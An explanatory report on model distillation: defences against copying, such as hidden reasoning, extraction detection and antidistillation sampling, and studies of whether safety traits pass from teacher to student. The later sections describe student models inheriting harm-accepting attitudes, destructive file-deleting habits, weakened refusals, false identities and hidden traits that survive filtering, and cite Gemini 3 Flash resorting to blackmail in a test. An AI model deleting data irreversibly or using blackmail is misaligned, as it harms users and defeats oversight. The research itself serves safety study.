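Anthropic has compared student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summaries of it. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, the first group scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the second scored 71.8%, leaving about 44% more problems unsolved. But 71.8% is not far below the 74% that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, so the students trained on summaries were still capable programmers. Measuring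 how much they learned from the summaries would also require their scores before training.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested removing the reasoning altogether. A student model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10,000 answers from a teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion. Without the reasoning, the student's score on competition mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, which was lower than before it had trained on the teacher's answers. Its score on short programming exercises rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.9%. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own logic, so a student can learn from the finished code. SWE-bench problems require a model to find a fault in a large existing program, which may be why hidden reasoning mattered more in Anthropic's test.

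Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Commercial models should lose much less, because they finish reasoning in private before they answer. Their customers mainly lose the chance to see how the model reached its answer, and outside researchers can't check the reasoning for signs that a model is planning to deceive its users.

Since the end of August 2026, Anthropic has prevented new API accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation with its newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This protects the hidden reasoning stored there, but some developers had to rewrite their software.

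### Holding the strongest models back

A developer can also offer its best model only to chosen customers, or use it only internally. Followers then cannot train on its answers, although they can still learn from an announcement that the capability is possible. The developer gives up sales, and most people who had a good use for the model cannot use it.

The best test so far is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. About five months later, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI could build complete attacks at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in a joint report with the House's select committee on China. This lag is within the four to seven months that AISI had measured for cyber skills generally, so restricting Mythos did not visibly lengthen the lead. Zhipu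 AI might have caught up sooner if it had been able to train on Mythos's answers, but this cannot be checked.

Holding back one model also does little to slow copying if followers can learn most of what they need from the next best one. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Zhipu AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which was commercially available to the public. Interconnected also expects restricted release to change little, because not every Chinese laboratory depends on distillation.

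A restricted model can still lengthen a lead by speeding up its developer's own research, whether or not anyone was copying.

### Detecting bulk extraction

Developers that want to keep selling a model can look for customers who are collecting training data. The American agencies advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that get far more use than their price would suggest. But individual accounts can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily match.

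Companies are more likely to recognise a distillation campaign if they compare what they have seen. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began doing this in early April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had set up with Microsoft for safety research. Sharing also makes it harder for a distiller to switch providers after one closes its accounts. The drawback is that competitors learn about one another's customers.

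In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest "by around 90 to 99 percent". The company protects stored reasoning and runs a filter that blocks attempts to extract it. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the first attempt, and since late September it has charged customers for blocked requests.

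These defences do relatively little harm to honest customers. 许 reports that the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, though customers still have to pay for those requests. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and each trillion would have brought in $10 million at Fable 5's listed price of $10 per million tokens read. The company points out that distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive, so a developer that considers only its own revenue has little reason to act.

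The reduction of 90 to 99% probably overstates the effect on followers. It counts reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), and followers can also learn from answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it notices. The campaigns were so large that even a small remainder could be useful. If Alibaba's exchanges came to 288 billion tokens, a cut of 90 to 99% would leave between 3 and 29 billion, and DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to train its R1 students.

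It is too early to tell whether the new defences have affected the lag, because models that Chinese developers released in late 2026 could draw on data collected before the defences were in place. Anthropic warns that its efforts may achieve little if distillers switch to less protected models.

### Altering outputs so that they teach less

A developer could instead give followers text that is bad to train on. But customers get the same text, so anything that spoils it for followers may spoil it for customers too. Jiang tested several simple versions of this with the same two Qwen models. In the table, the teacher's score measures the quality ordinary customers would get.

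| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's mathematics score | Teacher's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 60% |
| answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68% |

All three changes harm customers more than they hinder the student model. Jiang argues that a paraphrase that keeps an answer's meaning also keeps what a student model can learn from it.

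Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a more precise method in *Antidistillation Sampling*, partly because the threat of distillation pushes companies to hide their models' reasoning. As the teacher model writes, the method favours tokens that are plausible in context but would make a student model trained on them worse at a chosen skill, such as mathematics.

The developer can't see the follower's model, so it uses a small open model, the proxy, as a stand-in. It first works out which slight change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors in mathematics, and saves a copy of the proxy with that change. At each step, both versions then estimate how likely every possible next token is, and the developer compares them:

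Δ(token) = [log *p*<sub>damaged proxy</sub>(token) − log *p*<sub>proxy</sub>(token)] / *ε*

Here *ε* is the size of the change to the weights. A positive Δ means that the damaged copy likes the token more than the original does, so training on it should push a student towards the same damage. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(token) / *T* + *λ* × Δ(token))

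*T* is the temperature, and *λ* sets how strongly the method favours harmful tokens. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If *λ* × Δ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. Both tokens were reasonable choices, but the teacher now usually writes the one that is worse for a student. The method needs little extra computing, because the developer only has to run the small proxy twice for each token.

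Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a proxy and a student of about 3 billion each, from different companies. With the method at a fairly high setting, the teacher still got 70% of its answers right, and the student ended up worse than if it had not trained on the teacher at all. Raising the temperature alone did the same harm to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy loss of about 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher. It also finds that how effective the method appears depends on what one assumes the follower can do.

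A teacher's output can get worse for customers in ways that accuracy does not measure. Few companies would want to sell output like that in one of Savani and colleagues' examples, where the teacher correctly worked out a painter's monthly sales but began its reasoning with a string of unrelated words and a statement that it was not designed to help with sales calculations.

The protection may not last, either. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that the student largely recovers its lost performance after further reinforcement learning. They also think a company probably wouldn't accept even a 10% loss of teacher accuracy. Their models were small, but frontier developers routinely use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

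Later methods are designed to hinder distillation without making the model worse for customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't suffer. Students trained on the rewritten reasoning scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, about what guessing would give. The method can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that may later show that a student trained on the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so the changes are harder to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the text fluent.

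*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a method that alters the style of the reasoning only when a request looks suspicious. Most customers would then get normal text, but the method can work only as well as the detection does, and an honest customer wrongly flagged gets worse text without knowing why.

These methods mostly protect reasoning that customers can read, and the leading American companies already hide their models' reasoning. They would be most useful to a developer that wanted to show that reasoning again.

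### Secrecy about methods and limits on staff moves

Leaders can also slow rebuilding by publishing less. The copies of AlphaFold 2 and of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning suggest that this delays a strong follower by months at most. Secrecy also harms safety, because outsiders need training details to judge a model's risks or repeat a company's safety experiments.

Limits on staff moving between companies would slow the spread of tacit knowledge, but California generally won't enforce them. These limits would also mainly affect competition among American companies, since Chinese followers have hired few of the leaders' staff.

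### What governments have done

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House called on companies and federal agencies to share information about distillation campaigns and develop common defences. It also promised to explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable, while accepting that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI industry. The State Department then told American diplomats around the world to raise the matter with other governments.

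The September advisory by the three security agencies made three recommendations to American AI companies:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use
- subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that they gain less
- share intelligence with other model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access.

The second recommendation asks companies to use the least proven of the defences. Neither the memorandum nor the advisory made distillation illegal.

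Congress has been slower. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a second bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The House committees' joint report in November recommended penalties for illicit extraction and better sharing of threat information.

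Hansen and others also want the government to put distillers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. As of October, the government had not listed anyone for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). Zhipu AI was already on the list when it produced the model that matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills, so listing a company doesn't necessarily stop it from keeping up.

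*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also asked for tighter export controls. If Epoch AI is right that compute matters more than copying, controls on chips could lengthen the lead more than any of the defences against distillation.

China's government rejects the accusations, and in September it threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. It could respond by limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which Chinese authorities have discussed, according to a report cited in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This would hurt American developers that use Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi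 K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 itself.

### Objections

Nathan Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it confuses a standard training method with the abuse of access. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says its complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. A law against fraudulent access would not affect academic projects, but a broad law against training on another model's answers could prohibit work such as Stanford's Alpaca, which learned from a GPT model.

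Existing restrictions may hinder American developers more than Chinese ones. American companies that obey OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms can't use answers from GPT or Claude to build competing models, but they can legally learn from Chinese open models that may have learned from GPT or Claude. Sequoia Capital suggests that leading developers sell training rights to verified Western companies, perhaps only for older models and excluding the most dangerous skills. It expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese companies but not to end it.

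A developer that loses access can also look elsewhere. The newsletter Interconnected expects a Chinese training-data industry to emerge. Such an industry would face few barriers to entry, but for now quality is a problem. One Chinese team told the newsletter that the data it had tried from local suppliers was poor and a waste of money. Meanwhile, a developer that has been cut off could use open-weight teachers such as Kimi K3, which show their full reasoning. It might not lose much by doing so, since Lambert found that the strongest models are often not the best teachers.

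Interconnected suggests that leaders might do better to allow some distillation, because a student can never be more capable than its teacher and a follower that relies on copying will stay behind. That limit would hold if followers only imitated, but they also add their own reinforcement learning, and in Lebovic's tests some of their models beat their supposed teacher.

Fudan University predicts the opposite, that restrictions will raise costs for Chinese developers in the short term and push them towards more original work later. If so, the restrictions would lengthen the lead for a while and then help to shorten it.

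### How many months the measures could add

There seems to be no published estimate of how many months these measures could add to a lead. The earlier calculation for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gives a rough upper limit. It assumed that copying makes the follower four times as efficient as the leader, so ending all copying would add about three to seven months, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. Defences that halved the follower's efficiency, to twice the leader's, would add about 3.3 months at Tadepalli's rate of progress.

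These figures depend heavily on the assumed fourfold gain, which nobody has measured. If copying makes a follower only 1.5 times as efficient, ending it would set the follower back by less than two months, and the follower could recover some of that time by using human-made data or an open-weight teacher model.

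## Whether safe behaviour passes from teacher model to student

American officials and companies worry that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its caution. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and called this a national security risk. The opposite view is that a student picks up its teacher's dispositions, good and bad, along with its skills. If so, a company that trained a model on Claude's answers would also get some of Claude's caution, even if the company didn't want it.

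Anthropic is right that filters and monitoring can't pass to a student through the teacher's text, because they run as separate software around the model. Whether behaviour trained into the model itself passes on is disputed, and experiments from 2026 partly support both sides. Distillation on harmless material often weakens a student's refusals, but a student can also pick up its teacher's attitude to harm from answers that have nothing to do with harm.

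### How harmless training weakens refusals

Many students start out as released chat models that their developers have already trained to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that training survives distillation on harmless tasks. The study used three pairs of open models, each with a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a student of 2 to 3 billion from the same family. Budathoki and colleagues trained the students on a standard set of about 15,000 everyday instructions, weighting the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. They then counted how often the students complied with harmful requests.

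Budathoki and colleagues also varied the prompt template, the format in which a model receives its text. Chat software normally wraps a conversation in special markers that show who is speaking. They distilled each student once with these markers and once with plain text, then tested every student with the markers, as a customer would use it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded in two test sets, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The last column is for students trained on the same instructions without a teacher.

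| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat markers | No teacher, chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 27% | 27% | 31% | 29% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% | 32% |
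| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36% | 35% | 41% | 42% |

Every student complied with more harmful requests after distillation with chat markers. Distillation on plain text increased compliance much less, except for Llama on HarmBench. It also mostly preserved the student's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which training with the markers weakened. But students trained on plain text improved less at following instructions, which is usually the purpose of distillation.

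The last column shows that ordinary fine-tuning did slightly more damage than distillation on three of the six rows, so much of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind rather than from the teacher. The teacher clearly made things worse only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their figures suggest that the effect depends on the combination. When both Gemma models used chat markers, 51% of SORRY-Bench requests succeeded, compared with 17% or 18% when only one did, depending on which one.

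These student models already refused some requests, so further training could make them refuse fewer. A company that fine-tunes its own base model starts with one that refuses few requests or none, and it needs to know whether training on a careful teacher's answers would teach the model to refuse.

### An attitude to harm, learned from science questions

Besides refusing harmful requests, a careful model may pass up a profitable action that could hurt someone, even when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether this caution passes to student models whose training data never mention it.

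Tang and Yen made two teacher models from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B using 22 short scenarios that each stop at a decision. One teacher learned to continue the scenarios by accepting a risk to people, and the other by avoiding it. Tang and Yen then tested both on ManagerBench, where a model runs an operation and must choose between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25% of cases, the original model in 51% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. All three were about equally good at science questions and at following instructions.

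The teachers next answered the same science and mathematics questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher answered correctly, and trained a separate copy of each student on each teacher's correct answers. The table shows how often two of the students then avoided harm on ManagerBench.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
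|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | 28% | 45% | 52% |

Neither student shares a base model with the teachers. Granite is the more convincing case because it comes from a different company, while Qwen2.5 is an older relative of Qwen3. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker and Granite hardly changed, and they don't know why.

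Students of the harm-avoiding teacher passed up the practical option more often even when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned was probably a general reluctance to act.

The students showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The two teachers hardly differed on these tests either, with about 5% of HarmBench requests succeeding against each, so the result doesn't rule out refusals passing from teacher to student. It does show that two models can refuse about equally often and still behave very differently when a goal conflicts with someone's safety, and a company that checked only refusals would miss this difference.

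Much of the effect came from very few words. Tang and Yen looked for places in an answer where the teacher that wrote it and the opposite teacher would choose different next tokens. These "divergence tokens" made up about 2% of the text, and many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When students skipped them in training, the difference between the two Granite students shrank from 23 percentage points to 10, and between the two Qwen students from 28 to 20. Skipping the same number of other tokens did not shrink either gap. Neither kind of skipping significantly affected how well the students answered new science questions.

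The rest of the effect was hard to remove. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training, but students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student. The attitude also passed to students through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores what the student writes. With this method, Granite avoided harm in 43% of cases when trained with the harm-avoiding teacher and 33% with the harm-accepting one.

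Safety training after distillation, using pairs of better and worse answers, raised harm avoidance for every student but did not close the gap between students of the original and harm-accepting teachers. The gap narrowed from 17 points to 7 for Granite, but only from 15 to 13 for Qwen2.5. Plain fine-tuning on safe answers backfired. The students then avoided harm in less than 8% of cases and complied with about 60% of HarmBench requests, another sign that fine-tuning can damage safe behaviour even when the data are meant to improve it.

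### Owls in the numbers

The wording of a science answer might reveal something about the model that wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no such clues. They told a GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then discarded anything that referred to owls, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, and asked it about its favourite animal.

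The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Traits also passed through computer code and written mathematical reasoning, not only numbers. Harmful tendencies passed to students even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used could reliably find the trait in the data.

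Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It occurred when teacher and student had the same base model, or bases that behaved very similarly, but lists written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no such effect on a Qwen2.5 student. The signal seems to depend on the internal structure of a particular network, since a hidden meaning that any model could read would have affected the Qwen2.5 student too.

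Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that one small training step changes the teacher's weights by *d*. For any input, let *J* be the table that shows how much each output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J* × *d*. In the simplest case, the student takes one small step to reduce the square of that difference, which changes its own weights by

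*s* = *k* × *J*<sup>T</sup>*J* × *d*

Here *k* is a positive number that depends on the size of the step, and *J*<sup>T</sup> is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

*d* · *s* = *k* × |*J* × *d*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's own change, whatever the input. If the teacher has just learned to love owls, copying its numbers can only make the student like owls more or leave its preference unchanged. The proof would fail if the two models started with different weights, because their outputs would differ for many other reasons.

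The theorem assumes that each model takes a single small training step, that the data is unfiltered and that the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities directly, whereas the owl students took many steps on filtered text. Even under these assumptions, it does not guarantee that the student moves towards the teacher at all. One of the researchers said in an online discussion that he would not have predicted the owl result from the theorem alone.

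It's also unclear whether the owl students learned to like owls or just to mention them more often. One reader who repeated the experiment found that his student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often, but also named it as its least favourite about 1% of the time, which the original model almost never did. The student was also more likely to answer "owl" when asked for any three-letter word. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the same doubt about such tests, which can't distinguish liking owls from mentioning them. The harmful answers are harder to explain as a tendency to mention certain words. Some traits, including a tendency to seek wealth, did not pass to students at all.

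### How fragile the hidden signal is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is mostly a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on instead. In their experiments with open models, traits passed best when the add-on was medium-sized and less well when it was very small or very large. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

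Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. One student trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 50% of answers. When tested without that prompt, the same student mentioned them in 13%, not much more than the 9% before training. Developers of frontier models normally train all the weights, so on this evidence subliminal learning poses little risk to them. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the original GPT-4.1 results have the same weakness.

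Larger data sets make hidden traits easier to detect. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on between 1,000 and 40,000 number lists from teachers that each had one of 16 favourite animals. With the smallest set, the teacher's favourite stood out above all the other animals in only two of the 16 cases. Students often preferred a similar animal instead, such as a lion when the teacher preferred tigers. With the largest set, the teacher's favourite stood out in 14 cases.

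Dong and colleagues also trained students on number lists from a teacher that they had told to be evil. A student trained on 10,000 of these lists gave unsafe answers to 11% of open-ended questions, and one trained on 40,000 did so for 34%, compared with 2% for a control student. Human annotators put the 34% figure at 38%. Yet the student trained on 40,000 lists was about as likely as before to begin its reply to a harmful request with a phrase such as "Sorry". *Imprinting* reports the same pattern, in which a model's judgement got worse while its refusals looked much the same.

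With enough data, a teacher's traits may pass to a student built on a different base model. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, GPT or one of three other models, and removed every mention of the name from its output. After training on up to 100,000 examples, students built on Google's Gemma ranked the false identity first in all five cases. Animal preferences also passed between model families, though more weakly and less reliably. If this holds for larger models, a company that deletes the word "Claude" from its training data might still end up with a model that calls itself Claude. However, Dong and colleagues also used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply.

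König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's lost caution reaches a student with the same base model. They suppressed refusals in the teacher by subtracting the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. The weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the student trained on its answers. König and colleagues compared how often harmful requests succeeded against each model:

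transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

The control student learned from the original teacher's answers to the same prompts. A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the damage, and 1 means it inherited all of it.

| Strength of suppression | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
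|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | about 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe as their teacher refused less. So a student can lose refusals by training only on a teacher's harmless answers, at least when both models have the same base. The ratios are rough because they rest on 100 harmful prompts and one automated judge. The Llama-2 ratio at the strongest setting is even less reliable, because 19% of the teacher's outputs were garbled.

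Distillation barely affected the control students' refusals. These students learned from text that their own model had written, whereas Budathoki and colleagues' students learned from a larger teacher and from reference answers written elsewhere. Distillation may therefore weaken refusals most when the training text is unlike what the student would have written.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) paired two misbehaving teachers with each other's data. The data mostly affected how much misbehaviour the students picked up, while the teacher affected which kind.

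### Habits that filtering does not remove

A developer that doesn't want a student model to learn one of its teacher model's habits can delete every example of that habit from the training data. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested this filtering on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They trained a Llama teacher model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. They then had it plan 400 safe tasks, such as writing reports, and discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool.

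A student trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from the format of the plans rather than the teacher's habit. Students of a harmless teacher that wrote in the same format reached 6.9%, because its short plans taught them to act at once instead of investigating. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the tools worked and an agent could look around before acting. The first student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for the harmless teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

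The habit of acting destructively sometimes passed between model families. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher acted destructively 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, but in one of three training runs it became more careful than before. The rate varied even more, from 9% to 60%, when both models were Llamas. Students still nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. A habit that depended on a trigger phrase did not pass to students, though the teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

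It isn't clear what passed the habit to the student. A second model checked the filtered plans and flagged only one, and removing that plan did not reduce the effect. The filter may have given the student information about the habit by changing its mix of tasks, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans. But the habit also passed from teacher to student in larger models, where most of the plans survived the filter.

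Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the experiment closest to commercial practice and described it in an informal research update. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. Each run took its answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the original Olmo data, where older reasoning models had written them. The team then tested the resulting models for three unwanted behaviours of the finished Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was 2026, using blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly called its answers wrong.

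The student still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the answers, but not when they came from the Olmo data, Kimi or GLM. Since the prompts and the student were the same each time, those two behaviours must have come mostly from the teacher's answers. Distress, however, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

Deleting the obvious examples from the training data hardly helped. The team found 734 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned a date. When it dropped them, the student still doubted the date almost as much as before. When it kept the prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's, the doubts largely disappeared. The team saw the same pattern for blackmail when it dropped or replaced the answers to 540 prompts that led to role-play. When examples are deleted, the student fills the gap from the teacher's other answers, whereas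 replacement answers show it what to do instead. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

Google DeepMind doubts that this is subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The team suspects that the student either generalises from very mild examples that no filter catches, or infers what sort of assistant would give such answers and adopts the rest of its character. The team has not determined which explanation is right. Either would apply to good behaviour as well as bad, and could also account for the results in *Imprinting*.

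### Distilling safety on purpose

A developer can also use a teacher specifically to make its student safer. In one method, deliberative alignment, the developer gives the teacher, a reasoning model, a set of safety rules and a harmful request. The teacher reasons about the rules and writes a safe answer. The developer then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the student on the reasoning and the answer, so that the student learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

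Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether safe behaviour passes from teacher to student, using seven teachers and six students of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers reduced their students' general ability more than larger ones did. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

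The students learned the teachers' way of reasoning but kept some of their old behaviour. When a student gave an unsafe answer, asking again often produced a safe one. A student's internal activity was closer to its activity before training when it gave unsafe answers than when it gave safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and chose the one whose activity least resembled that of the student before training. This cut the success of harmful requests by 28% to 35% on three tests, but also reduced scores on two general tests by about 8% and 11%. The pattern persisted after reinforcement learning. A follower that distilled a leader's refusals would therefore probably still have to address unsafe behaviour from its own base model.

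A follower may not need the leader's model to teach its own model to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher from a copy of the student by adding the internal pattern associated with refusing. This teacher refused everything, including harmless requests, so imitating it fully would have made the student useless. Li, An and colleagues instead trained the student to match the teacher only on the 50 tokens that the teacher favoured most compared with the original model. They needed only 100 harmful prompts.

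The average success rate of harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Both models were already fairly safe, so these results don't show that the method can create refusals in a base model that has none. They do suggest that a developer can cheaply strengthen a competent chat model's refusals.

### What each kind of behaviour needs

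The results conflict much less if we distinguish between refusals of harmful requests, general dispositions, and traits hidden in unrelated data.

| Behaviour | Does the student need examples of it? | Does it need the teacher's base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | yes, on present evidence, to learn it; no, to lose it | no, if it has examples |
| General disposition, such as avoiding harm at work | no, ordinary answers can be enough | no, but the effect varies between pairs of models |
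| Hidden trait passed through unrelated data, such as number lists | no | usually, though a very large data set may make up for it |

Refusals are the safe behaviour least likely to pass from teacher to student. A company that collects millions of Claude's answers to programming questions gets few refusals, and has reason to discard those because they don't help its model write programs. A base model trained on the remaining answers has little to learn refusals from, and a chat model trained on them may become less likely to refuse than it was before. But none of these experiments tested whether a base model can learn to refuse from a careful teacher's harmless answers.

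The same company's model might still pick up some of Claude's working habits, such as whether it checks before deleting a file. This can happen without examples or a shared base model, and a company that didn't know about it would have no reason to block it. The model would pick up Claude's faults just as easily. Subliminal learning in the strict sense probably matters least here, because Moonshot AI and Alibaba don't have Claude's base model. It is a bigger concern for a company that trains new versions of a model on an older version's output.

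It is uncertain how much these findings matter for frontier models. Apart from Google DeepMind, most of these researchers used students of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many trained only small add-ons to the student. They usually gave the teacher its trait artificially, with a prompt, a few scenarios or a change to its internal activity, which probably makes the trait stronger and simpler than anything a real developer would pass on by accident. Other models graded most of the open-ended answers. Human annotators broadly agreed with the automated judges in Dong and colleagues' study, but few of the other researchers checked this. In the experiments on inherited traits, researchers did not follow distillation with the long reinforcement learning that a frontier developer would use.

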